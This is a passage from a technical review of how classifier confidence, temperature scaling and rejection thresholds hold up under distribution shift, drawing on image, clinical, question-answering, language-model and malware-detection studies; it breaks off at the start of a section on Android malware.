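Suppose a model separates two species of beetle by length, with $z = x - 20$ for a length of $x$ millimetres, and every beetle in the training data measures between 17 and 23 mm. At 23 mm the confidence is 95%. At 40 mm it is above 99.9999%, although the training data has no beetles of that size and the animal may well belong to a third species. Confidence rises with distance from the boundary between the classes, and an input far from all the data is often far from the boundary too.

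Many deep networks also become more confident far from their training data. They are often built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so the whole network is piecewise linear. Along a straight line away from the data, the input eventually enters a last piece, where each raw score changes at a constant rate with distance. Unless the two highest scores grow at exactly the same rate, the difference between them increases without limit and the confidence approaches 1. Pixel values have a maximum, so a photograph can't move arbitrarily far, and the argument doesn't prove that every unfamiliar photograph gets a confidence near 1. It shows only that nothing in the design makes confidence fall with distance. Training doesn't correct this, because the training loss covers only the training examples.

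Confidence can also stay high because the network responds little to a change in its input. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. They added synthetic cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to satellite and aerial images and compared the features before and after. On an index where 1 means the images keep their arrangement relative to one another, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images averaged about 0.82, against 0.61 for encoders pretrained on everyday photographs. Yet the satellite encoders lost just as much of the information needed for the task. For about 14% of their test images, the features moved more than the median and the predicted label was wrong despite a confidence above 0.9, compared with 6% for the other encoders. The paper offers these correlations,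 which come from a single random seed, as support for a hypothesis about the cause.

### Why an old temperature need not fit new data

Temperature scaling fits a single constant $T$ to old labelled data. In the two-class case, the confidence becomes $1/(1+e^{-z/T})$, where $z$ is the logit. For inputs with $z = 5.89$, the raw confidence is 99.7%. If the model is right on 95% of them, $T = 2$ gives the correct confidence. If a shift lowers the model's accuracy on them to 80%, $T$ would have to be 4.25.

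No single value of $T$ suits both periods. At $T = 4.25$, the model would assign 80% confidence to the old inputs even though it is right on 95% of them, so a threshold of 0.95 would send them all to reviewers. An operator also needs labels from the new stream, or a substitute for them, to find out that 4.25 is the right value for that stream.

### The founding comparison under rising shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of confidence methods on increasingly shifted data. They fitted every method to ordinary training and validation data, then tested it on data they altered step by step. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they applied 16 types of image distortion at five intensities, producing 80 altered test sets for each dataset. For Criteo, a collection of 37 million online advertisements labeled by whether the user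 clicked, they replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones. This roughly imitates a live advertising system in which codes appear and disappear.

The methods included the unadjusted highest class probability, temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks, and dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off. Ovadia and colleagues reported quartiles of the expected calibration error across the altered test sets. The table gives the median and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the altered sets exceeded.

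| Method | CIFAR-10: median / upper quartile | ImageNet: median / upper quartile | Criteo: median / upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

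Under shift, temperature scaling more than halved the median calibration error on CIFAR-10 and reduced the upper-quartile error by a much smaller proportion. The common summary that it fails under shift is therefore too strong for the image results. On Criteo, however, it was worse than no correction.

Ensembles degraded least on images. At the upper quartile on ImageNet, their calibration error was less than half that of any other method in the table. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the ordinary ones under medium and heavy shift, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come simply from its size. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. But on Criteo, dropout had the best calibration, and the ensemble's was slightly worse than the plain probability's.

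A method's results on an ordinary test can be a poor guide to its behaviour under shift. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but the best probabilities on heavily shifted ones. It was hard to train on larger problems, and its calibration error on Criteo was 0.254.

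Confidence was less reliable on inputs from outside the known classes. With most methods, digit classifiers gave high confidence to images of letters. In a genomics test, networks trained on ten classes of bacteria were tested on sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 others. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time. An operator who expected at most 10% errors at that threshold would get more than 35%. This error rate depends on how many of the test sequences come from unknown classes, since the model can't classify any of those correctly.

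### Larger pretrained models and newer corrections

The models in the 2019 comparison are small by current standards, and nearly all of its shifts are artificial. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers 420 models trained on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new mammogram scanners, a different staining procedure for tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places. It compares training from scratch with fine-tuning foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad image collections.

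The fine-tuned models were clearly better calibrated under shift, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues applied. In an additional experiment, they traced the gain to pretraining rather than model size. Ensembles of three models improved calibration further, and combining fine-tuning with ensembling gave the best results overall. The 2019 finding about ensembles therefore holds on natural shifts and with stronger models.

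Correction after training also worked better when Roschewitz and colleagues fitted the temperature on the old validation data plus a set of unrelated texture images about a tenth as large. For single models, this improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones. Plain temperature scaling with the texture images worked at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data.

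The likely reason is that temperature scaling has only one parameter, $T$, so the textures can reduce overconfidence only by raising $T$, which lowers confidence on every input. This would also explain why calibration on unshifted data often got worse, just as $T = 4.25$ made confidence on the old inputs less accurate in the example above. The textures provide only a general margin against overconfidence because they contain no information about the shift that actually occurs. For ensembles, they often made calibration worse, and the study recommends calibrating each member on ordinary data before averaging.

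Correcting an underconfident model can also do harm. Suppose a group of inputs has $z = 1.39$, which gives a raw confidence of 80%, but the model is right on 95% of them in the old data. Fitting then gives $T = 0.47$, which raises the confidence to 95%. If a shift lowers accuracy to 80%, the raw confidence would be correct, but the corrected model is overconfident.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes underconfidence in CLIP and SigLIP, two newer models that learn to match images with text. Ordinary classifiers, by contrast, tend to become somewhat overconfident under shift. The paper's remedy is to set the newer model's temperature on the unlabelled test data so that its predictions are close to those of an ordinary classifier. Some of the ordinary classifier's overconfidence may carry over as a result.

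*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tested calibration corrections on recent image models. The corrections improved calibration on unshifted data and under mild corruption, but could make it worse under severe corruption, most clearly in one model, EVA. After correction, the recent models still had lower calibration error under severe shift than older ones.

Lehmann and colleagues' results on satellite images show that pretraining does not always keep confidence calibrated. On clean images, the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial data had an average calibration error of 0.034, and the general-purpose ones 0.038. Under the heaviest synthetic cloud, calibration error ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 across the 16 encoders, while mean accuracy fell from 84% to 15%. The satellite encoders became more overconfident than the general-purpose ones, even though their training data was more relevant. These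 results need not contradict Roschewitz and colleagues, who compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch. The only encoder without pretraining, which uses random filters, had the worst calibration under heavy cloud.

Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would have helped little, because the encoders' calibration rankings on clean images were almost unrelated to their rankings on images with moderately severe cloud (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.07, where 1 means complete agreement and values near 0 mean no relation). Temperature scaling and ensembles didn't counteract the loss of calibration. But these ensembles were a much weaker test than averaging separately trained networks, because their five simple classifiers shared a single encoder and so received the same distorted features. A Gaussian-process classifier, which computes a distribution over possible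 functions instead of a single one, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Full cloud cover is an extreme test, since even a person may be unable to tell what lies underneath. The encoders should still have given such images low confidence and rejected them, but they mostly did not.

Language models have a similar problem. *CALIBER* (2026) trains them on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning about a question. The method also improved calibration on difficult science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA), but the paper calls calibration outside the training distribution "challenging". A language-model classifier that screens messages for harmful content depends on its threshold in the same way, and the wording of those messages changes after training. Results on question answering don't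 show how reliable its confidence would be on them.

### Calibration over calendar time in clinical models

Clinical records provide evidence about shifts that occur naturally. Two of the studies below, by Davis and colleagues and by Kopanitsa, measured calibration over time. The study of the MIMIC-III database measured only discrimination, and the study of insurance claims used discrimination to test whether a shift had occurred.

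Discrimination is how well a model separates patients who have an outcome from those who don't. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than one without it. The failure AUROC used for rejection instead compares wrong predictions with correct ones, so a stable clinical AUROC doesn't establish that a rejection rule still works.

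Over nine years, Davis and colleagues (2017) followed models that predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients. According to the summary in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019), the models largely maintained their performance, but calibration deteriorated in several model types.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found a similar pattern in systems that clinicians were using. The study covers four systems in one large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. System A predicts transfer to intensive care, B predicts sepsis, C supports diagnosis from laboratory data, and D predicts adverse outcomes from scans. The main measure is the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when predicted risks are too extreme.

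| System | AUROC: validation / first six months / later | Calibration slope: validation / first six months / later |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 |

The slope multiplies the log-odds of the predicted risk, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. With System A's later slope of 0.71 and no other change, a predicted risk of 5% corresponds to an actual risk of 11%. A system that accepted "no transfer" for such patients at 95% confidence would be wrong more than twice as often as stated. System A also began to overestimate risk on average, which would lower the 11% to about 8% if the slope and the average overestimate come from the same fitted line.

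In System A, the confidence interval for the slope in the first six months lies entirely below the one from validation. In System B, the two intervals only touch, at 0.93. The intervals for AUROC overlap in both systems, so an operator who watched only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. System D is an exception, since its discrimination fell as much as any other system's. The study has a single author and doesn't identify the systems, so others can't easily check it. Some of the apparent overestimation may also come from the systems' own success, because treatment after an alert may keep a patient from needing intensive care.

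A change of hospital can have the same kind of effect as a change of year, but a larger one. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid-cancer model on patients from another location. Its AUC (AUROC) stayed close to 0.90, but its calibration slope was 0.304 and only 61% of the predicted number of events occurred.

### Record systems and insurance claims

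Nestor and colleagues studied 21,877 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital that replaced its record system in 2008. The new software gave every measurement a new code, so heart rate changed from item 211 to item 220045. A model that used the raw codes would no longer receive values for the old heart-rate variable, although clinicians still measured heart rate. The AUROC of a random forest that predicted death fell by up to 0.29 from the first test year, even with yearly retraining on all earlier data. The largest fall was 0.06 when the 181 measurements were grouped into 68 medical concepts using clinicians' knowledge.

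The study didn't measure calibration, so its results don't show how far predicted risks were from actual ones. But a drop that large means the ranking of patients got worse, which recalibrating a single risk score can't fix.

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, examined how common harmful shifts are. They created 1,010 tasks, each to predict one of 242 health outcomes in one year between 2015 and 2020. For each task, they trained one model on data from the current year and another on data from the previous year, then tested both on current data. They counted a task as shifted if the newer model's AUC was significantly higher, by more than 0.01.

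By this standard, 9.7% of the tasks shifted in the whole population, and 62 of those 98 tasks were from 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. At least one subgroup shifted in 93.0% of the tasks, though this isn't the share of patients affected. An algorithm searched for patients on whom the older model did worse, then tested that subgroup on separate data. The search could use the outcome as well as the patient's characteristics, so an operator can't always tell whether a patient belongs to such a subgroup when the model makes its prediction.

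Neither percentage measures calibration, but one case in the study shows how calibration can fail. In 2019, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped covering inpatient consultations. Among patients with congestive heart failure, the share who received one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. A model that had learned the old rate and still gave these patients a 7.5% chance of a consultation would overstate their chance about fourfold.

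Average accuracy can hide a calibration failure in a subgroup. Suppose a tenth of the predictions made at 95% confidence come from a subgroup where accuracy has fallen to 80%, and the rest are still 95% accurate. The operator sees an overall error rate of 6.5%, slightly above the 5% limit, while the subgroup's error rate is 20%, four times the limit.

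## Does rejection still lower error on shifted test sets?

On most shifted test sets, a model that rejects its least confident answers still makes fewer errors than one that answers everything. But the error rate on the remaining answers can be far above the limit the operator chose, and for some groups of inputs, rejection barely lowers the error rate or even raises it. The early evidence for both the benefit and its limits came from two 2020 studies. Much of the later research has sought better confidence scores, and only some of it tests a threshold chosen before the shift.

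### Mixed questions and neglected groups

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied a system when only some of its users' questions resemble its training data. They trained BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. Half of each test set came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, such as trivia questions or questions about news articles.

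| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Ideal ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The ideal ordering accepts every correct answer before any error, so multiplying its coverage by its 80% accuracy gives the model's overall accuracy, $0.749 \times 0.8 \approx 0.60$. Without rejection, the model would be wrong on about 40% of the questions. Rejecting answers when the model's highest probability is low halves this error rate, but the system then answers less than half of the questions.

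The main problem was that the model was more overconfident on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. Equal overconfidence on both would not have changed how the questions ranked by confidence. But suppose the model is right on 70% of the SQuAD questions it answers with 70% confidence, and on only 50% of the trivia questions it answers with 80% confidence. A threshold of 0.75 then accepts the trivia questions and rejects the SQuAD questions, even though the model is more accurate on the SQuAD questions.

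The calibrator is a second, small model that predicts whether the first model's answer is right. It uses the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. It worked better when its training data included 1,600 questions from an unfamiliar collection different from the one in the test. The texture images helped temperature scaling in a similar way. Training BERT itself on the extra questions helped less, giving 51.8% coverage at 80% accuracy. Averaging 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off gave 57.5% coverage but took 30 times the computation.

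Kamath and colleagues used the test labels to find the thresholds behind these coverage figures. An operator who had set the threshold using only SQuAD would not have known which threshold gave 80% accuracy on the mixture.

Average accuracy can also hide groups that rejection doesn't help. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) examined five datasets in which models learn a misleading shortcut. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model that reads X-rays can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who are most likely to be undiagnosed.

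They divided each dataset into groups by correct label and by the presence of the shortcut feature, then applied one threshold to everybody. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. The group with the lowest initial accuracy did much worse:

- On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, reducing average coverage to 50% raised this group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.
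- On the X-rays, bird photographs and online comments, accuracy in the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On CelebA, where the model identifies hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy in the worst group fell. The more confident the model was about these photographs, the more likely it was to be wrong.

This test data had not shifted, but the result matters for streams whose mix of groups changes. If a MultiNLI stream went from containing only the next-worst group to containing only the worst, selective risk at the same threshold would rise from 5% to 25%.

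Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with a quantity they call the margin, $M$. It equals the model's confidence when the prediction is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong, on a scale where zero means a probability of one half. A threshold $\tau$ rejects everything between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so the accuracy on accepted inputs is

$$\text{acc}(\tau) = \frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}.$$

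Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. In a group with a mean margin of 2, rejection raises accuracy from 97.7% to 99.8%, which cuts the error rate more than tenfold. With a mean of 0.5, accuracy rises from 69% to 82%. With a mean of $-0.5$, it falls from 31% to 18%, because most of the confident predictions in that group are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric margin distributions of a suitable shape, accuracy before rejection determines whether rejection helps or harms. The mixed results on three of their datasets show that real margins don't always have such a shape.

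They also compared the actual rule with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random across groups. Accuracy in the worst group was substantially lower under the actual rule. Training the model to perform equally well on all groups largely fixed this, and rejection then raised accuracy in every group. This training requires group labels, so it can't be counted on to help a group that nobody identified before deployment.

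### One score for three kinds of error

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) looked for a single score that would reject errors on both ordinary inputs and inputs that look different, as well as any answer to an input from a class the model has never seen. They call this last case label shift, though the term usually refers to changing class frequencies. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch some inputs from unknown classes, but would also reject unfamiliar inputs the model gets right and accept familiar ones it gets wrong.

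Their score uses the network's raw class scores instead of its probabilities. If $z^{(1)}$ is the highest and $z^{(2)}$ the second highest, the confidence margin is

$$s = z^{(1)} - z^{(2)}.$$

In the earlier example of temperature scaling, inputs with raw scores of $-2, -3, -3$ and $0, -0.1, -3$ swapped ranks when the temperature rose. Their margins are 1 and 0.1, and temperature divides both by the same number, so the first input always stays ahead. At a temperature of 3, for example, the margins are 0.33 and 0.033. A second version, the geometric margin, first divides each class's score by the length of that class's weight vector, which turns the score into a distance in the network's feature space. When an input belongs to an unknown class, Liang and colleagues expect no raw score to be clearly higher than the rest, so the margin should be small.

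They tested the scores on ImageNet with EVA, a large image classifier. They added photographs with moderate synthetic corruption, photographs from unknown classes, or both. Each cell below gives the average selective risk over coverage levels up to 10%, followed by the average over all coverage levels.

| Test images | Confidence margin | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.16% / 2.4% | 3.2% / 3.4% |
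| Ordinary and corrupted | 0.24% / 4.8% | 4.5% / 5.9% |
| Ordinary and unknown classes | 1.0% / 11.7% | 13.1% / 12.6% |
| All three | 0.34% / 5.4% | 5.2% / 6.6% |

The margin is much larger at low coverage, where a cautious operator would work. When the test set includes unknown classes, highest probability has a higher error rate among its most confident tenth of answers than over the whole curve, so an operator who kept raising the threshold would eventually make the system less safe. Both scores still have lower error than answering everything, which gives an error rate of about 34%. That figure combines EVA's ordinary errors with the unknown classes, which make up about 26% of that test set. Unknown classes make up under 2% of the test set in the last row, so that row provides little evidence about them.

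The margin's advantage over highest probability did not carry over to two natural shifts from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with real changes in data. On wildlife camera pictures from new locations, average selective risk at coverages up to 10% was 1.8% with the margin and 1.4% with highest probability. On product reviews by new users, the two scores were nearly equal. Several scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did much worse on the wildlife pictures.

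In a synthetic example, Liang and colleagues added increasing noise to points from four classes. The margin was the better score under mild noise but lost its advantage at high coverage once the classes were thoroughly mixed. They consider this case less worrying because nobody would deploy such a poor classifier, but on a live stream the classifier is already in use when the noise arrives.

### The likelihood ratio and distance to past errors

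*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses, to whether a model is right or wrong on an input. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs among correct predictions and $p_w(x)$ the density among errors. For any fixed share of correct predictions rejected, the rule that accepts the fewest errors ranks inputs by $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ and rejects those with the lowest values.

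This ordering is the same as Chow's. If the model is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid x)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid x)} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}.$$

The first factor is the same for every input, so sorting inputs by the ratio gives the same order as sorting them by the probability of being right. The lemma is useful in practice because it suggests estimating two densities, which doesn't require calibrated probabilities.

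To compute Δ-KNN, one of their scores, the operator runs the classifier on labelled training examples and stores the network's internal features for each, in one list for correct predictions and another for errors. For a new input, the method finds the nearest examples in each list, typically 25 to 50, and averages the logarithms of their distances. The score is the average for the errors minus the average for the correct predictions. An input at a distance of 2 from its correct neighbours and 4 from its wrong ones gets $\ln 4 - \ln 2 = 0.69$. With the distances swapped, it gets $-0.69$.

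An input far from everything, at distances of 20 and 21, scores 0.05, which ranks it between the other two instead of at the bottom. Δ-KNN alone therefore does not reject an input for being far away.

The other score, Δ-MDS, replaces the neighbours with class averages and a shared measure of spread, computed separately for correct predictions and errors. This assumes that the features are roughly normally distributed. Heng and Soh got their best results by adding a logit-based score, usually the confidence margin, multiplied by a constant so that neither part dominates. The table shows AURC times 100, the average selective risk in percent over all coverage levels. The image columns average results over ImageNet and three shifted versions of it (new photographs, sketches and synthetic corruptions), each mixed with the original test images.

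| Score | EVA, images | CLIP, images | Product reviews, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 5.4 | 11.5 | 13.9 |
| Confidence margin | 4.1 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 3.9 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 4.0 | 6.4 | 13.8 |

On images, most of the improvement comes from the margin, and distance adds a little more. On reviews, the best combination scored 13.6, barely better than the highest probability alone. The distances need few labels. With 0.1% of ImageNet's labelled examples, about one per class, Δ-KNN plus margin matched the margin alone when used with CLIP on ordinary images.

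Normalised AURC helps separate the quality of the ranking from the model's errors. It is 0 for an ideal ordering and 1 for one no better than chance. For EVA with Δ-MDS plus margin, plain AURC more than doubled, from 2.3 on ordinary images to 5.5 on the set with sketches, while normalised AURC rose only from 0.155 to 0.172. The ranking therefore worsened much less than the error rate. Mixing the two kinds of image may have helped the ranking, because a score that only distinguishes sketches from photographs separates many errors from correct predictions.

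Heng and Soh say that their framework covers shifted inputs automatically, because $p_c$ and $p_w$ include every input the model gets right or wrong. This is true of the ideal ratio, but the stored lists contain only past examples. Under concept shift, the method can still count a stored example as a correct prediction when it now belongs in the list of errors.

### A threshold fixed before the shift

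*SHIFT-JEV*, an October 2026 preprint by Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, tests a threshold chosen in advance, which neither study of scores does. It tests language models that choose from a list of options, as software might when it routes support tickets. The model receives numbered options, and the probability it gives to each number serves as the confidence in that option.

They fine-tuned two small versions of the open language model Qwen3, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four tasks that included news topics and film reviews. They then tested nine shifted environments:

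- three new tasks: Banking77 (bank customers' messages in 77 categories), Twitter-Fin (financial news posts in 20 topics) and MMLU (exam questions);
- two versions of the news task with heavily skewed class frequencies;
- requests from CLINC150, half of which fit none of the named categories and should get the answer "none of the above";
- three altered option lists, with the options reordered, reworded or joined by a near-duplicate of an option.

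Three random seeds give 27 tests for each model. The target was a selective risk of at most 10%. Saeed and colleagues set the threshold using fixed sequence testing from *Learn then Test*, with labelled data from the four familiar tasks and two further tasks that represented future shifts.

They compared the model's highest probability with a learned score that predicts errors from that probability, its gap to the second highest, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. The full SHIFT-JEV method adds signals about the answer's format and, for the smaller model, the answer's consistency when the options are rotated. It sets its main threshold on the familiar tasks alone and can apply a stricter threshold to an unfamiliar input. The conformal baseline answers only if its prediction set contains a single option.

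| Rule at a 10% target | 0.6B: coverage / risk / tests above target | 4B: coverage / risk / tests above target |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% / 35.8% / – | 100% / 19.9% / – |
| Highest probability | 43.4% / 16.0% / 15 of 27 | 55.5% / 7.7% / 5 of 27 |
| Learned score | 37.9% / 6.4% / 5 of 27 | 55.8% / 4.8% / 3 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% / 5.2% / 4 of 27 | 60.1% / 6.2% / 6 of 27 |
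| Conformal sets | 53.6% / 24.5% / 14 of 27 | 73.8% / 12.1% / 9 of 27 |

The threshold procedure allows a 10% chance of failure, so if its guarantee held on the shifted data, we would expect at most about three failures in 27. The learned score comes close to that, but the highest-probability score on the smaller model does not. These counts are only descriptive because the three seeds share test items. The conformal sets miss the target so often because they control how frequently the set omits the right option, not the error rate among accepted answers.

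The learned score ranks errors no better than highest probability, with almost the same AURC on the smaller model and a slightly worse one on the larger. Its advantage, which AURC doesn't measure, is that one threshold suits more of the tasks. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a probability of, say, 0.6 means different things with two options and with 77, and the learned score takes the number of options into account. On the larger model it accepts as many inputs as highest probability, so its lower risk isn't simply a result of rejecting more inputs.

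The averages understate risk because an environment where the system answers nothing counts as zero risk. In simulated streams with the first seed, the larger model with the learned score answered nothing on Banking77, Twitter-Fin or CLINC150. Its mean risk was 5.3% over all nine environments but 7.9% over the six where it answered anything. On MMLU, it answered two thirds of the questions and got 16% of those wrong.

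At a stricter target of 5%, full SHIFT-JEV had no violations, but it answered almost none of the shifted inputs (0% on the smaller model and 1.4% on the larger) and could not certify any threshold in five of six runs. The labelled sample was too small, since one error among 60 accepted cases gives an upper bound of 6.3%. In one run, the strictest threshold failed and stopped the sequence, although looser ones would have passed. The learned score, with its larger pooled sample, did answer inputs at the 5% target, but on the larger model it exceeded the target in 7 of 27 tests, compared with 6 for highest probability.

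No confidence threshold would have made the smaller model reliable on Banking77 or Twitter-Fin. Even among the 5% of its answers with the highest confidence, 30–60% were wrong. Much of the problem on Banking77 is the long list of options. The model's accuracy fell from 81% with 5 candidate categories to 62% with 20 and under 19% with all 77.

A separate test, not included in the nine environments, removed the correct option, so every possible answer was wrong. With the first seed and the learned score, the smaller model rejected 33% of these questions, compared with 39% when the options were only reordered. The larger model rejected 14%, compared with 9%. There was little sign that either system detected the missing answer.

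Routing unfamiliar inputs to a threshold meant to be stricter had little effect, because the threshold from the stand-in tasks was rarely stricter than the one from the familiar tasks. Applying the stricter of the two thresholds to every input worked better. With the SHIFT-JEV score, this rule reduced the failures at the 10% target to 3 and 2 of 27, but it lowered coverage on the larger model from 60.1% to 52.7%. Saeed and colleagues found the rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

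Distance from the familiar data was also a poor confidence score. Used alone, it gave a failure AUROC of 0.54 on the smaller model and 0.50 on the larger, about the same as guessing. Heng and Soh also found that plain distance to the training data did worse than the margin. Distance became useful in their tests when they compared the distance to past errors with the distance to past successes.

Saeed and colleagues also simulated streams that change partway through. Alarms based on distance or on the risk score detected 97–100% of complete changes to new tasks or new classes within about 13 inputs. They missed nearly every change in class frequencies, but a test on the model's predicted labels detected 95–99% of those. Switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm reduced the share of MMLU streams above the 10% target from 98% to 44% on the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% on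 the larger one.

They then retrained the models on labelled data from the new tasks and kept an update only if it clearly improved accuracy on held-out examples. On the smaller model, this method reached 70.5% average accuracy, compared with 66.3–68.1% for five other methods. On the larger model, it scored slightly below them because 80 held-out examples were too few to confirm a small improvement. With new thresholds set from 160 examples per task, the retrained models answered 45% and 67% of CLINC150 requests with error rates below 5%. They still answered no Banking77 requests, and 27–40% of the few answers accepted on Twitter-Fin were still wrong.

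### Fewer video frames, similar confidence

An input can also change by losing information. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames of each video and then with only 6. The model gave a confidence score with each answer, and the system rejected answers that scored below a fixed threshold of 0.71.

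| Frames | Error, answering everything | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18 | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

Median confidence stayed at 0.9, and mean confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. When the model was asked for a single letter, the probability it gave to its chosen option rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't indicate when it lacks evidence.

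The table supports a milder conclusion. Confidence should follow accuracy, and losing two thirds of the frames raised the overall error rate by only about four percentage points, so confidence should not have fallen in proportion to the frames lost. The threshold also worked, since selective risk did not rise, although with 161 accepted answers the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 6% to 15%. The stronger evidence for Ortiz's view comes from showing the model only the first half of each video. Accuracy on the single-letter version fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while mean confidence fell only from 0.87 to 0.86.

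### Which gains persisted?

Whether the gain persists on these tests depends on which of the three meanings of "the gain persists" is used. The figures for Saeed and colleagues use the learned score at the 10% target, and they count environments with no answers as having zero risk.

| Test | Error without and with rejection | Limit set in advance | Rejection rate, before and after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
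| Kamath and colleagues, highest probability | 40% → 20% | not tested | not compared |
| Jones and colleagues, worst group on CelebA | error rises | not tested | not compared |
| Saeed and colleagues, 0.6B | 36% → 6% | exceeded in 5 of 27 tests | 41% → 62% |
| Saeed and colleagues, 4B | 20% → 5% | exceeded in 3 of 27 tests | 11% → 44% |
| Ortiz, 6 frames | 27% → 9% | none set, but risk unchanged | 36% → 46% |

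The gain usually persists on average in the first sense, meaning that rejection gives a lower error rate than answering everything. This also holds for the margin scores on ImageNet and for Rabanser and Papernot's corrupted images. The clear exceptions are groups in which the model's confident answers are mostly wrong, and an average doesn't reveal them.

There is much less evidence on whether promised limits hold, because most of these studies plot a curve on the shifted data without setting a threshold. In the one study that sets a threshold, the outcome depends heavily on the score and the model, and the safest-looking results come partly from environments where the system answers nothing.

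The gain is most vulnerable to increases in the reviewers' workload. The larger model in the SHIFT-JEV study sends about 1,100 of every 10,000 inputs to reviewers on familiar data, but about 4,400 on shifted data. The reviewers in the base example could handle only 2,500.

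## What happens over months of real drift?

Live data keep changing, whereas a shifted test set only shows how a model performs before and after one change. Operators also usually respond to live changes by retraining the model and resetting the threshold. The most detailed evidence on selective prediction under these conditions comes from Android malware detectors. Over 30 months of recent apps, the better confidence scores still lowered the error rate of accepted answers. But most scores became worse at picking out errors, and most rejection rates drifted from their target.

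Android apps suit such a test because researchers can sort them by when they appeared. AndroZoo, a public archive, holds millions of dated apps, and antivirus programs supply the labels. The data also keep changing because malware authors make money by evading detection. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case in which a new family of malware matches harmless apps in every feature the detector uses. This would be a concept shift, like the new expense policy, and the detector's confidence would give no sign of it.

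Analysts can check only a small part of the stream. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day, so it matters which apps a rejection rule sends to analysts and how many.

### Testing in time order

Malware is rare enough to make the ordinary error rate misleading. If one app in ten is malicious, a detector that calls every app harmless is wrong only 10% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report F1. If a detector correctly flags $T$ malicious apps and makes $E$ errors, counting both missed malware and false alarms, then

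$$F_1=\frac{2T}{2T+E}.$$

A detector that flags nothing has an F1 of 0, and a perfect one has an F1 of 1. Harmless apps that the detector correctly clears don't enter the formula.

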